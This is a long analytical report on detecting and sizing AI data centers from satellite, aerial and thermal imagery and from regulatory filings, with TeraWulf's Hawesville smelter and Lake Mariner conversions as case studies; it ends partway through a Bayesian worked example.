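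The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) considers the main parts of a data center identifiable in images with a resolution of about 50 cm or finer. A substation looks like a gray slab with thin steel frames and box-shaped transformers. Backup generators are pale, container-like boxes without fans, evenly spaced along the side of a hall. Cooling towers have a few very large round fans. A big building with trucks and loading bays around its edges is more likely a warehouse than a data center.

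Distinguishing the small fans on an air-cooled chiller requires imagery with a resolution of 30 cm or better. If the 24 fans on the Trane machine stand in two rows, each takes up a little over a meter. That is about four pixels at 30 cm but only two at 50 cm, where neighboring fans blur together. A 5.5 m cooling tower fan is 11 pixels wide even at 50 cm.

| Resolution | Usual source | What an analyst can recognize | What stays unclear |
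|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | Sentinel-2, free | Cleared land, roads, large roofs | Every individual machine |
| 50 cm | Commercial satellites | Substations, generator rows, cooling towers | Number of fans on each chiller |
| 30 cm or finer | Best commercial satellites, aircraft | Chiller fans, electrical connections | Everything indoors |
| 3.5 m, thermal | Specialized satellites | Which parts of a site are warm | What the heat comes from |

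High-resolution satellite images are infrequent because they are expensive. FAS puts the price of a recent one at hundreds to several thousand dollars, and clouds can obscure the site. Airplanes and drones are useful only when someone already knows which site to fly over, but they fly low enough to record finer detail. They can also photograph a site at an angle to show exhaust stacks and the sides of machines.

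Construction is the easiest activity to follow because it changes a large area over many months. In the United Arab Emirates, the developer Khazna announced on April 21, 2025 that the steel structures of its Ajman data center were complete, but an image taken 18 days earlier shows unfinished foundations. FAS judged from later images that the steel was only nearing completion around August, though it acknowledges that Khazna may have meant something narrower by "steel structures". Khazna also pushed back its schedule, first promising operation by the third quarter of 2025 and later completion of an initial phase by December 2026.

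### Estimating power from cooling equipment

Epoch AI looks for three features that together distinguish a modern AI data center from a warehouse or factory: cooling machines with fans on top, rows of backup generators, and a substation. It usually starts with a lead. For example, after reading that Amazon had data centers somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi, Epoch AI searched images of the county for freshly cleared land, found suitable buildings, and confirmed them by their resemblance to an Amazon site in Indiana.

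To estimate power, it identifies the type of cooling, counts the units, and measures their fans and floor area. It converts these measurements into a capacity for each unit with a statistical model based on the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. Then:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

facility power = IT power × peak PUE

Cooling overhead is the ratio of cooling capacity to IT power and should fall between one and the peak PUE. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for companies like Google and Amazon and 1.4 for others, unless it has better information.

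The hypothetical site's 80 chillers of 1.5 MW each imply 100 MW of IT power with an overhead of 1.2, and 130 MW of facility power with a peak PUE of 1.3. If the owner had also bought 16 spares, which look exactly like the other chillers, an outsider who counted all 96 would estimate 120 MW of IT power.

Google's seven-tower building in Omaha is the best published check on the capacity part of the calculation. Epoch AI's model gives 210.5 MW for the towers' 14 fans, each 5.5 m across, and a permit document gives the towers' water flow as 144,480 gallons per minute. By industry convention, three gallons per minute correspond to one cooling tower ton, which is 4.396 kW of heat:

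144,480 ÷ 3 × 4.396 kW ≈ 211.7 MW

The two figures differ by less than 1%. However, Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* lists only 79 MW of IT power per building, while dividing 210.5 MW by an overhead of 1.2 gives 175 MW, more than twice as much. Spare towers and a margin for hot, humid days might explain part of the gap. The permit therefore supports the estimate of how much heat the towers can remove, but not the method of converting that figure to IT power.

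### How large the errors are

Epoch AI has compared its model's predictions with other evidence, such as IT power calculated from a known number of chips. The predictions were between 77% and 118% of those reference values. If the error for a new site stays within that range, a prediction of 100 MW means the true figure is between about 85 and 130 MW.

Errors will probably be larger for new sites, because Epoch AI adjusted the model using some of the same reference data, and the largest error was higher before the adjustment. More broadly, Epoch AI estimates that 80% of IT power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. If the estimate is 100 MW, the true value would be between 71 and 140 MW for about four sites in five.

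Mistaking one type of cooling machine for another can cause much bigger errors. When Epoch AI applied its cooling tower model to Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin, the result was 1.5 GW. The machines were air-cooled condensers, which remove much less heat than cooling towers covering the same area. Epoch AI noticed the error because 1.5 GW was unrealistic for a building of that size, but a mix-up that produced 150 MW instead of 100 MW would be harder to catch.

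The method doesn't work on Amazon's standard buildings, which have no obvious cooling fans outside but can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium AI chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as racks draw more power.

Several independent sources can narrow an estimate of facility power. For the Abilene site, Epoch AI used six, including company reports, chip counts and the cooling model. These gave estimates of 139 to 190 MW per building, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW.

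All these figures describe capacity. Average consumption at the sites that Epoch AI covers is typically 60–80% of capacity, because of idle time and maintenance. Anyone estimating a site's electricity bill or emissions from photographs would have to correct for this difference, because a fan looks much the same from above at any speed.

### Colossus, a data center in an old factory

xAI's first Colossus data center is a useful test for conversions because the company put it inside the closed Electrolux factory in Memphis. FAS studied an image from October 19, 2025. It identified the main hall by its large, flat, white roof and its central position, but noted that the roof alone might not have been enough without the equipment around it.

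The image shows three substations. Memphis Light, Gas and Water, the local utility, had published planned capacities for two of them, 8 MW and 150 MW. The third is about as large as the 150 MW one, so FAS inferred that it could supply roughly the same. This agrees with the utility's statement in May 2025 that xAI was receiving 150 MW and had requested another 150 MW. Comparing sizes is a reasonable way to estimate a substation's capacity, but the utility's figures were already public, so this case doesn't show how accurate an analyst's estimate would have been without them.

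FAS also found cooling towers and air-cooled chillers. It considers Epoch AI's calculations for the site, which range from about 200 to 500 MW, consistent with the expected 300 MW, but a range that wide would also be consistent with a much larger or smaller site. The 300 MW is also the planned grid supply, whereas Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* now gives 340 MW for the servers alone. At a peak PUE of 1.2 to 1.4, the whole site could draw about 410 to 480 MW. On-site gas turbines could supply the demand above 300 MW.

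The September 2025 image shows the site partway through its switch from chillers to cooling towers, when xAI had removed some of the chillers and was still adding towers. Epoch AI's estimate of the site's IT power fell from 340 MW in July to 268 MW in September, then returned to 340 MW in November. Anyone relying on the September image could have underestimated the site's power by about a fifth, even after identifying every machine correctly.

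Epoch AI's estimate can now be better checked against figures from Anthropic, which agreed in May 2026 to use all of the site's computing capacity. Anthropic described that capacity as more than 300 MW and over 220,000 chips, which is close to the estimate if Anthropic meant IT power.

### The turbines in the aerial photographs

The best-known discovery at Colossus came from a flight for the Southern Environmental Law Center. A photograph from the flight, dated March 31, 2025, shows rows of gas turbines beside the building. FAS reports that 35 turbines were visible by April, although xAI had been offered permits for 15 temporary ones in 2024.

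FAS calls this a "clear violation" of what the company was allowed, based on its own reading of the permits. Photographs can show how many turbines were on the site, but whether xAI violated its permits also depends on which turbines needed one, and rules for temporary engines can differ from those for permanent ones. After public complaints, xAI began removing turbines, and in July 2025 it received approval for 15 permanent ones. The law center appealed that permit as well and submitted more satellite images. FAS counted 12 turbines in the October image, fewer than the 15 approved.

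FAS points out that a sharp satellite image could have shown the same turbines. The flight mattered because someone ordered it at the right time and compared the number of turbines with the permit. At an old industrial site, the same comparison could check a list of backup generators, which may be years out of date or include machines the owner never installed.

Images also have to cover a large enough area to include power equipment outside the data center buildings. For Colossus 2, xAI installed gas turbines just across the state border in Mississippi, possibly to get faster approval, according to Epoch AI. Cleanview, which tracks energy projects, reports that the turbines stand on the site of a former power plant and that medium-voltage lines carry the electricity to the data center buildings. One of those buildings is a former warehouse, and an image of it alone would leave out most of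 the power equipment.

### What differs at a smelter, mill or mine

Construction of a new data center on farmland is visible long before the site opens, but a factory conversion can be much faster. At Omaha, Google began clearing land in November 2021, and Epoch AI estimates that the first building started operating in April 2024. At Colossus, the first visible change was a new road on April 24, 2024, and Epoch AI estimates that the converted factory had 139 MW of IT power by September 2, 131 days later. Someone who bought a sharp image every three months might have seen the work only once or twice before the servers started.

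A closed smelter already has two of the usual signs of a data center, a substation and very large roofs, so neither is evidence of servers there. New cooling equipment and generators therefore matter much more than they would elsewhere, and the analyst has to establish that they are new. A steel mill may have old cooling towers and large fans for collecting furnace dust, which an analyst could mistake for a server hall's cooling system. Ruling out everything that appears in an image from before the closure should prevent most of these errors.

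If images showed that a smelter's owner had removed the rectifiers and their transformers from beside the potline halls, that would help rule out a return to aluminum, because the pots could not be restarted without them. It would not help rule out demolition or some other new industry.

During new construction, exposed foundations can sometimes reveal how many rows of racks the builders are planning for, according to FAS. Reusing an old potline hall hides this clue too, because the roof covers the floor throughout the conversion.

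Bitcoin mines have the opposite problem, since they are already data centers of a sort. Most cool with outside air, so a new yard of chillers or dry coolers is good evidence of conversion, especially if generators arrive too. This evidence is weaker at the minority of mines that use liquid cooling, because they already have similar equipment outdoors.

Smaller conversions are harder to recognize. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) says that satellites reliably detect facilities above 10 MW and might miss smaller ones. The paper takes this threshold from earlier work without testing it, and it seems optimistic for a reused building. The Massena mine, for example, was well above 10 MW in its first year but fit inside a single potline. FAS limited its study mainly to sites of at least 50 to 100 MW because smaller ones may occupy existing buildings and lack the distinctive equipment.

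### Thermal images

An ordinary photograph can show that a chiller has arrived but not whether it is running. Epoch AI's opening date for Omaha's first building is partly an assumption, based on the roof having been complete for six months and the equipment around it having looked finished for five. A thermal camera records infrared radiation from warm surfaces, so it could replace part of that guess with a measurement.

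The satellite company SatVu launched HotSat-2, which takes thermal images at up to 3.5 m resolution, on March 30, 2026. Free thermal images from the Landsat satellites have a resolution of about 100 m, so a whole data hall covers only a few pixels. Even at 3.5 m, a 2.2 m wide chiller is narrower than a pixel, but a row of chillers should appear as a warm strip only when the chillers are running.

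SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* claims that thermal images can reveal that a data center has started operating days or weeks before a public announcement, and can show when only part of a campus's equipment is drawing power. The idea is physically sound, but SatVu sells the images, and the claim would be more convincing if it were checked against known opening dates. The company also advertises monitoring "regardless of weather", although thick cloud blocks thermal infrared much as it blocks visible light.

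Heat is poor evidence of AI because a megawatt of bitcoin-mining machines gives off as much heat as a megawatt of AI servers. SatVu's image of Rockdale, Texas, for example, shows heat escaping from a large bitcoin mine. SatVu did not name the mine, but Riot Platforms has one in the town that uses 700 MW, according to *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center*. Payload's *SatVu Plans to Target Data Center Market with HotSat-2* reports that SatVu's first satellite, HotSat-1, took the image before its camera failed.

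Thermal images should show a conversion to AI more clearly at a closed smelter than at a bitcoin mine. A smelter that closed years ago is cold, so steady warmth along a new row of coolers would be a clear change. A restarted steel mill would also be warm, but its heat would be concentrated around the furnace and casting machine. A bitcoin mine that switches to AI may be equally hot before and after, and the main change would be where the heat leaves the site.

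The brightness of a thermal image is also a poor measure of megawatts. A cooling tower relies on evaporation, so it can look cooler than a dry cooler that removes the same amount of heat. Wind and air temperature also affect the brightness.

Frequent images would make start dates more precise. DataCentreNews UK reports that SatVu says its cameras work day and night, and that a future group of its satellites could pass over a site up to 20 times a day. For now, Epoch AI also uses thermal and ordinary drone video to judge whether a data center is operating.

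### Automated searches

A person can check a few hundred sites for fans and generators, but searching a whole country that way would take too long. FAS describes automated detection of data centers as "primarily conceptual". A program would need many training images and would have to distinguish data centers from other industrial buildings, which trained analysts also find difficult.

Research on related tasks is further along. *Aperture* (2026) introduces a collection of 800 industrial sites for testing whether software can recognize a facility by its parts, as a person would recognize a steel plant. Each image covers about 4 square kilometers and is 4,096 pixels on a side, or roughly 50 cm per pixel. Substations and rows of generators are visible at that resolution, so the approach might also work for data centers. But labeling an image known to contain an industrial plant is much easier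 than finding a few hundred sites among all the buildings in a country.

False alarms are the main obstacle to finding AI data centers by searching images of every building. *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026) used a map with over 64 million American buildings. If 500 of them were AI data centers, a program that found 90% of those and wrongly flagged one in every 1,000 other buildings would find 450 data centers and raise about 64,000 false alarms. Fewer than 1% of its alerts would be correct. The study started from lists of known addresses and had people review the images by hand. Even then, some images were out of date and some addresses led to the wrong building on a campus.

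This is much less of a problem for old industrial sites because there are so few of them. A few dozen American smelters are listed as closed or idle, and their locations are public. If a program wrongly flagged one in ten of 30 sites, it would produce about three false alarms per check, which a person could review in an afternoon. Quarterly images of those 30 sites would cost $120,000 a year at $1,000 each. Free Sentinel-2 images could reduce that cost by showing which sites had changed enough to justify a sharper image.

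Change-detection programs can already find construction in those free images, at least at known sites. In *Quantifying Vegetation Loss Around the Largest U.S. Data Centers*, Janosov found a detectable break from construction at 19 large data center sites between 2020 and 2025, and a substantial loss of vegetation at 14. The vegetation measure would be much less useful at a smelter, where the new equipment may stand on old concrete, so a method trained on farmland could easily miss a conversion.

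Some automated screening doesn't use photographs. *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (2026) trained a program on public disclosures about each facility's infrastructure to identify those likely to be used for AI. For companies that were not in its training data, the program raised the share of likely AI sites in a list but could not firmly establish whether each site was one. Such a list could help an analyst decide which images to buy.

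### The dispute over what images are worth

In late 2024, the AI policy researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued that satellite images are of limited use for tracking the spread of computing power. According to FAS, they argued this because the number and type of chips and the power consumption are difficult to determine from a picture. FAS agrees that images cannot show indoor hardware, but says they are still valuable for independently checking construction and visible equipment, and for roughly estimating capacity.

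Epoch AI's later results support FAS's view on power capacity. An estimate that is usually within a factor of 1.4 is accurate enough to distinguish a 100 MW site from a 300 MW one. Heim and Pilz's point about consumption is still valid, because a half-empty hall can have all its chillers installed.

Epoch AI rarely knows which chips a building contains, so it infers them from the owner, the date and what that company has been buying. In Omaha, it assigns 79 MW to each of the first three buildings but estimates that their computing power equals that of about 40,000, 48,000 and 111,000 NVIDIA H100 chips. The largest estimate is almost three times the smallest, mainly because of assumptions about newer chips, and this difference would not be visible from above.

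How much this matters depends on what the images are for. A town checking whether a developer has installed more generators than its permit allows only needs to count them. A government checking an international limit on AI training needs to know about the chips, and possibly about many smaller sites working together. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* therefore recommends concentrating on the chips and their supply chain, while also monitoring data centers. Baker and colleagues consider satellite, aerial and infrared images most useful when combined with inspections of the racks inside suspect buildings.

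## What records did two real conversions leave?

Hawesville has an unusually full public record, mostly because Kentucky's utility regulator had to approve the power contract and officials asked TeraWulf many questions first. The record is thinner for Lake Mariner, the former coal plant in New York where TeraWulf has been moving from bitcoin mining to AI. The two cases show what records can contain, but they are a poor guide to what a secret project would look like, because TeraWulf is a listed company that announced both projects and wants investors and customers to notice them.

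### Hawesville in order

The earliest dated record is a wildlife habitat survey by the environmental consultancy ERM, *Threatened Endangered Habitat Assessment* (2025). It is dated December 19, more than six weeks before TeraWulf bought the smelter. The survey became public eight months later, when TeraWulf's lawyer, Kurtz (2026), filed it with the Kentucky Public Service Commission on August 18 after the commission's staff asked for the completed environmental studies.

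News of the sale came out much faster. *Century Aluminum Sale to TeraWulf Brings New Data Center Plans* (Boling, 2026) reported it the same week, using a federal securities filing. The power contract took a little longer to become public. TeraWulf and two utilities signed it on March 20, and one of the utilities, Big Rivers Electric Corporation, filed it 25 days later. It entered the case record on May 1, according to the Kentucky Public Service Commission's July 10 *Order* (2026). Most of the later filing dates below come from the commission's *View Case Filings* (2026).

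| Date | Event or document | Content | When the public could see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 19, 2025 | Habitat study | Survey for the "Hawesville Site Project" | August 18, 2026 |
| February 2, 2026 | Sale of the smelter | About 750 acres, for $200 million and a 6.8% stake | Same week |
| February 24 | Public meeting | Slides describing a 480 MW site for cloud and AI customers | That evening; slides filed August 14 |
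| March 20 | Power contract | 482 MW over five 161 kV circuits | Filed April 14, in the case record from May 1 |
| April 30 | Wetland survey | Survey for "Project Raylan" | August 18 |
| May 27 | Archaeology memo | "Wildcat Data Center", about 475 acres | August 18 |
| June 11 | Answers to the attorney general | 370 MW of computing, a new substation | Same day |
| June 29 | Answers to the commission's staff | Liquid cooling, 10 MW of backup, two buildings | Same day |
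| July 6 | Lease | Anthropic as tenant for 20 years, 401 MW | Same day |
| August 14 | Energy plan | Permits granted and still to come | Same day |
| Week of August 17 | Start of demolition | Removal in stages, including hazardous materials | Same week |
| August 21 | Approval of the power contract | Terms and follow-up studies | Same day |
| August 27 | Noise study | Predicted noise at full load | Same day |
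| September 9 | Supplemental energy plan | Follow-up to the August plan | Same day |
| November | Fluor's building contract | Three data center buildings | Same month |

An outsider who found the contract in the spring would have known the load, voltage, street address and customer's legal name about four months before demolition began. W.Media's *Kentucky regulators approve 482 MW power deal for TeraWulf's Justified Data Campus* (2026), citing the local newspaper, reports that demolition and cleanup began in the week before August 24. Until then, a satellite image would probably have shown little more than a closed smelter.

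The building contract was an even later sign. Seattle DJC's *Fluor to build $4B data campus* (2026) reports that Fluor will develop and construct three buildings, but TeraWulf had already held a kickoff meeting with Fluor on March 10. By June, TeraWulf was telling officials that it had begun early procurement and made "soft awards" to important subcontractors. It didn't list the equipment, so the statement shows little more than that buying had started.

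The commission decided the power case quickly after opening it. It suspended the contract through October 13 to investigate the terms, but approved it more than seven weeks before that date. TeraWulf had asked for a fast decision in May, warning that a delay could affect its financing, construction schedule and planned start of power use in September 2027, according to the Kentucky Public Service Commission's *Order* (2026) of June 3.

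### When AI first appeared

The title of Century Aluminum's *Hawesville to be redeveloped into high tech campus* could describe either a chip factory or a data center. Three weeks after the sale, TeraWulf showed about 200 residents slides that described the site as "designed for large cloud and AI computing customers". The slides contain the earliest clear mention of AI in the papers TeraWulf attached to its August energy plan. The March contract refers only to "a new data center", and its terms would suit either a cloud provider or a bitcoin mine.

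Big Rivers Electric Corporation's *Response to the Initial Data Requests of the Attorney General* (2026) added more detail to the regulator's file in June. In it, TeraWulf mentioned AI only when describing staffing at Lake Mariner, and a footnote quoted the company's description of its business, which included bitcoin mining. But TeraWulf expected the tenant to spend more than $10 billion on servers and related equipment, or about $27 million per megawatt for 370 MW. That is almost the same as the $26 million per megawatt that Epoch AI's cost figures imply for the servers and networks of an AI data center.

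A more specific clue came eighteen days later, when Big Rivers Electric Corporation passed on TeraWulf's description of the cooling system. The commission's staff had asked how it would work, and the answer described water loops "serving liquid cooled equipment". Ordinary cloud servers seldom need liquid cooling. By June 29, a careful reader could have concluded that AI was the most likely use, even if TeraWulf had never mentioned it.

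The tenant's name became public a week later. *Bitcoin miner bets on AI with $19B deal in Kentucky* (Skibell, 2026) reports that the site should give Anthropic about 400 MW by 2028.

Nearly all of the technical detail came from answers to officials' written questions. Residents raised concerns about bills, noise, air pollution and water at a July meeting, according to WEKU's *KY utility regulator OKs electricity contract for TeraWulf's Hancock County data center* (2026), but the commission had ruled that it would take no evidence there. If a developer needs no special power contract, officials may never ask such questions, and the answers may never enter a public file.

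### One site under many names

Someone searching for this project would have to know several names for it. ERM used "Hawesville Site Project" in December, and the *Hawesville Wetland Delineation* (2026) used "Project Raylan" in April. In May, two of ERM's archaeologists wrote about the same site in Nixon and Madson (2026), *Wildcat Data Center, Hancock County, Kentucky*. The legal owner is Justified DataPower LLC. Century's 6.8% stake is in another TeraWulf affiliate, Raylan Data Holdings, according to Construction & Demolition Recycling. TeraWulf's public name for the site is the Justified Data Campus. (Raylan Givens is the hero of *Justified*, a television series set in Kentucky, so a viewer might have guessed that two of the names belonged together.)

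The contract also keeps the old pricing point named after the smelter, "BREC.Century", where the regional grid operator calculates the price of power for the site. A search for new pricing points would therefore miss the data center.

The street address is a better way to link the records. The sale record and the power contract both list 1627 State Route 3543. The contract also lists the owner's office as 9 Federal Street in Easton, Maryland, and names Nazar Khan, TeraWulf's chief technology officer, as the person to receive notices there. Anyone who looked up the office address or Khan would have found the parent company. Acreage is less useful, since the securities filing gives about 750 acres, W.Media 790 and the archaeology memo 475. The memo may cover only the part that TeraWulf plans to build on.

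### What remained of the smelter's power supply

Five 161 kV circuits ran to the smelter, and all five will serve the data center. At full load each would carry about 96 MW. If one failed, the other four would have to carry about 120 MW each.

TeraWulf's federal filings list an energized substation among the assets it bought, but Big Rivers told officials in June that TeraWulf intended to build a new one. Big Rivers will disconnect the five circuits from the smelter's substation and connect them to the new one. At its own end of the lines, in the Coleman switchyard, the utility will replace nine circuit breakers, 18 disconnect switches, 15 surge arresters, and the relays and meters for all five lines.

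TeraWulf has to pay for this work in advance. Big Rivers estimates $3.6 million for the lines and $7.7 million for the switchyard, or $11.3 million in all. That is less than 6% of the site's $200 million cash price, which suggests the utility has little to change. TeraWulf's main gains from the smelter were land, transmission lines and the ability to draw 482 MW.

The new substation will probably need new power transformers, unless TeraWulf moves the old ones. At a power factor of 0.95, a 482 MW load requires about 507 MVA, or seven 75 MVA transformers plus a spare. TeraWulf might well choose fewer, larger units. If it needs new transformers, they must arrive in less than the average lead time for it to meet the planned September 2027 start.

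The line work includes two fiber-optic ground wires for the utility's protective relays, not the data center's internet connection. The utility had no reason to describe the separate data cables that Anthropic will use.

### Why one site has three capacities

The power contract is for 482 MW of facility power, the lease covers 401 MW of IT power, and the August energy plan gives about 370 MW of computing. The peak PUE is therefore about 1.20 using the lease figure and 1.30 using the energy plan's.

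The lower computing figure, 370 MW, is the older one, although it appears in the later document, the energy plan. The plan repeats an answer that TeraWulf gave on June 11, nearly four weeks before it announced the lease, so the lower figure does not show that TeraWulf reduced the design after signing.

TeraWulf hasn't publicly explained the increase. Both figures are almost exactly 482 MW divided by a round number. Dividing by 1.3 gives 371 MW, and dividing by 1.2 gives 402 MW. TeraWulf probably began with a cautious allowance for cooling and electrical losses and later adopted a smaller one, which would leave 81 MW instead of 112 MW for everything except the servers.

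The cost estimates are consistent with a design that was still changing. In June, TeraWulf expected to spend $3.5 billion to $4.0 billion, at $9.5 million to $10.0 million per megawatt. Dividing the low total by the low rate gives 368 MW, and the high total by the high rate gives 400 MW. The number of buildings also changed, from two in the June answers to three in Fluor's contract.

Different counting methods could also explain part of the gap. TeraWulf used "compute capacity" and "critical capacity" in the same June answer, apparently for the same thing, while reports on the lease use "critical IT load". If one figure left out some network or storage equipment, the two could differ without any change in the cooling. For most purposes 401 MW is the better number, because it is more recent and is the capacity Anthropic is paying for.

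None of these figures shows how much electricity the site will use. For the first six years of full service, the utilities will base several charges on at least 482 MW, even if the servers draw half of that, so their income from those charges will be a poor measure of the site's activity.

Receipts from a local tax could help estimate how much electricity the site actually uses. The school district taxes electricity purchases at 3%, and TeraWulf expects this to raise about $7 million a year at full load. That implies annual purchases of about $233 million, or roughly $55 per megawatt-hour. If the district received only $5 million and the price of power stayed the same, the site would be using very roughly 70% of its full load. This measure is crude because power prices vary and some charges are fixed, but public estimates of a data center's actual consumption are scarce.

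### Permits, water and backup power

By mid-August, TeraWulf had most of the environmental approvals it needed to begin construction but had not yet applied for the one that would list its generators.

| Permit | Status on August 14 | What TeraWulf disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Construction stormwater | Coverage obtained | Erosion and sediment controls |
| Water withdrawal or transfer | Approved | No more than the smelter's authorized volume |
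| Floodplain construction | Issued as Stream Construction Permit No. 37387 | Work within the Ohio River floodplain |
| Air permit for emergency equipment | Still to be applied for | Backup generators and fire pumps |

The site is also in a state program for contaminated industrial land. TeraWulf filed the two detailed contamination assessments under seal, arguing in its confidentiality request that they contain risk evaluations that would help competitors (TeraWulf, 2026). The public record therefore covers the wetlands and wildlife habitat, but not what the smelter left in the soil. By contrast, Maryland has published cleanup letters for the former Eastalco smelter.

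TeraWulf's June answers help explain the water approval. In its February slides, the company promised no "process water withdrawals". In June it said that wells on the site would supply 400,000 to 600,000 gallons for the first filling, and that it might spray mist on the outdoor coolers for about 150 hours a year. It expected misting to use at most 5% of its permitted annual withdrawal. If the permit matches the smelter's consumption of 550,000 gallons a day, 5% is about 10 million gallons a year. The February promise may still be accurate if misting doesn't count as process water, but residents could reasonably have understood it to mean no withdrawals at all.

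Each of the two buildings then planned at Hawesville would hold about 1.39 million gallons of coolant, or roughly 7,500 gallons per megawatt of IT power. That is more than three times the ratio at TeraWulf's proposed site in Lansing, New York. At Hawesville's ratio, the hypothetical 100 MW site would hold about 750,000 gallons instead of 217,000. The volume depends heavily on the design.

Most of this liquid would arrive already mixed with antifreeze. If the wells supply 600,000 gallons in total for both buildings, trucks would have to bring nearly 2.2 million more, or about 360 loads of 6,000 gallons. People living nearby would notice the deliveries on a rural road but might not know what was in the trucks.

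TeraWulf plans only 10 MW of temporary backup generation at Hawesville, about 2% of the contracted load, for network rooms and building systems across the whole site. Four 2.8 MW generators would be enough. Estimating the site's size from its generators would give a figure almost 50 times too low, a much worse error than at Port Washington. Because TeraWulf needs so few large generators, their two-year lead time is much less of an obstacle to opening in 2027.

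The lack of backup matters more because of the power contract. In the most severe grid emergencies, when the grid operator orders rotating outages, Big Rivers may cut the data center's supply before almost any other customer's. The data center would then have only its 10 MW of generation, and most of the AI servers would have to stop. Anthropic has evidently accepted that risk or expects such emergencies to be very rare.

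The air permit may eventually add details such as generator models and limits on running hours. When the commission approved the power contract, it ordered TeraWulf to file its noise and air-pollution studies within 30 days of finishing them. Justified DataPower's *Raylan Data Center Noise Summary Report* (2026) was filed six days later. The Kentucky Public Service Commission's *View Post Case Referenced Correspondence* (2026) also lists the supplemental energy plan of September 9, but no air study.

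### Lake Mariner, from coal to bitcoin to AI

Lake Mariner is in Barker, New York, on the site of a 685 MW coal plant. In February, a contractor's announcement described 750 MW as the site's planned capacity, and TeraWulf's new building with more than 160 MW of IT power was still to come. TeraWulf used Lake Mariner as a model when it presented the Hawesville project, and one of the slides, also from February, describes the plant as "redeveloped into 750 MW AI campus", which suggests a finished project.

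The 750 MW figure is harder to interpret than Hawesville's 482 MW. The contractor's slide doesn't specify whether the figure is facility power or IT power. 750 MW is also more than the coal plant generated. A plant's lines carry electricity out to the grid, so its old output is only a rough guide to how much power the grid can deliver to a new customer there. A signed power contract would clarify both what the figure measures and how much power the grid can deliver.

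TeraWulf ran the bitcoin mine and is also building the AI halls, so the conversion didn't require a sale of the site. Most of the evidence for the change concerns new buildings and equipment. A trade account covers the steel frame and rooftop cooling units, TeraWulf describes rack radiators and direct-to-chip cooling, and the job advertisement mentions coolant distribution units.

These accounts are more specific about cooling than most permits would be, and they make AI use at Lake Mariner very likely. But nearly all come from TeraWulf or companies it does business with. At Hawesville, by contrast, executives had to verify their answers under oath, and officials could ask follow-up questions.

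Some of the best information about Lake Mariner, in New York, is in the Kentucky file rather than New York's records, because TeraWulf used the site to justify its job and cost forecasts for Hawesville. TeraWulf told the attorney general that its estimate of $9.5 million to $10.0 million per megawatt matched its experience at Lake Mariner and at Abernathy, Texas. At that rate, a 160 MW building at Lake Mariner would cost about $1.5 billion to $1.6 billion before the tenant installed any servers.

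### The two trails compared

| Trace | Hawesville | Lake Mariner |
|---|---|---|
| Change of owner | Sale in February 2026 | Not needed for the move from mining to AI |
| Power | 482 MW in a signed contract | 750 MW in slides and a contractor's announcement |
| Cooling | Water loops and liquid-cooled equipment, in answers to officials | Rack radiators and direct-to-chip cooling, in company accounts |
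| Staffing | Number of people in each position | Totals, in the Kentucky case |
| Visible from above | Demolition from August 2026 | Large steel frame and rooftop cooling units |
| AI tenant | Anthropic, announced in July 2026 | Fluidstack, named by TeraWulf |
| Early mention of AI | TeraWulf's slides of February 24, 2026 | Already an AI campus in the same slides |

We can date the first clear mention of AI at Hawesville fairly well from the February slides, because the sale had closed only three weeks earlier. At Lake Mariner, the first sign of the change from mining must be older than the slides, because TeraWulf was already using that site to advertise its AI business by then.

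The documents described here include no shipping records, and none connects an imported transformer, chiller or server to either site. This might mean that TeraWulf bought mainly from American factories, that contractors received the goods, or only that nobody has published a match. It is also early at Hawesville, where many of the servers will not arrive until 2027 or 2028.

The largest difference is in the power records. At Hawesville, a reader can check TeraWulf's public claims against a contract, two sets of answers and a regulator's order. The new substation, the misting and the 10 MW of backup became known through these records, and none of them was in the slides residents saw in February.

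## Can the evidence tell AI computing from other uses, and how much does it miss?

Public records and images can usually show that an idle plant has become a data center, but they are much worse at showing whether its servers run AI. They also miss many sites. Epoch AI's public database probably covers less than half of the world's AI computing.

### Four explanations for new activity

When cranes and electricians return to a smelter that has been closed for years, the owner may be building an AI data center. It may also be building a data center for other work, such as web hosting or company software, or installing bitcoin-mining machines, as at Massena. Or it may be restarting the plant, as Century Aluminum originally expected to do at Hawesville within a year.

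A trace helps to choose between these explanations only if it is more likely under one than under another. Electricity use often fails this test. A load that stays flat day and night distinguishes a data center from an office block, but Koopmanschap and Barten point out that bitcoin mines, smelters, chip factories and paper mills have the same pattern. They cite a US government count of 137 cryptocurrency sites with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, an average of 75 MW each.

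Heat has much the same weakness, because heavy industry gives it off too. SatVu, a thermal imaging company, also wants to use its satellites to monitor blast furnaces and cement kilns, according to DataCentreNews UK.

The ratings below are rough judgments. "Fits" means that the trace is unsurprising under that explanation but does little to support it.

| Trace | AI data center | Other data center | Bitcoin mine | Restarted plant |
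|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat load of 100 MW | Fits | Fits | Fits | Fits a smelter, but not an electric steel mill |
| Large yard of chillers or dry coolers | Strongly for | Strongly for | Against, but some mines use liquid cooling | Strongly against |
| Long row of generators | For | Strongly for | Strongly against | Against |
| Two new fiber routes | For | Strongly for | Against | Against |
| Job advertisement for direct-to-chip cooling | Strongly for | Against | Against | Strongly against |
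| Delivery of servers with AI chips | Very strongly for | Against | Strongly against | Strongly against |
| AI company named as tenant | Very strongly for | Strongly against | Strongly against | Strongly against |
| New rectifiers or furnace transformers | Strongly against | Strongly against | Strongly against | Strongly for |

The traces easiest to see from outside, such as chillers and generators, have nearly the same rating in the first two columns. The traces that suggest AI rather than other computing are mostly indoors or in private contracts.

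### A worked example

Bayes' rule shows how much a trace should change an estimate. For each explanation, multiply its starting chance by the probability of seeing the trace if that explanation is true. Then divide by the total for all the explanations, so that the chances add up to 100%:

new chance = (starting chance × probability of the trace) ÷ total for all explanations

Suppose the four explanations start out equally likely, at 25% each, and an image then shows a large chiller yard. If the probability of such a yard is 0.9 at an AI data center, 0.8 at another data center, 0.2 at a mine and 0.05 at a restarted plant, the chance of AI becomes:

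(0.25 × 0.9) ÷ (0.25 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.05) ≈ 0.46

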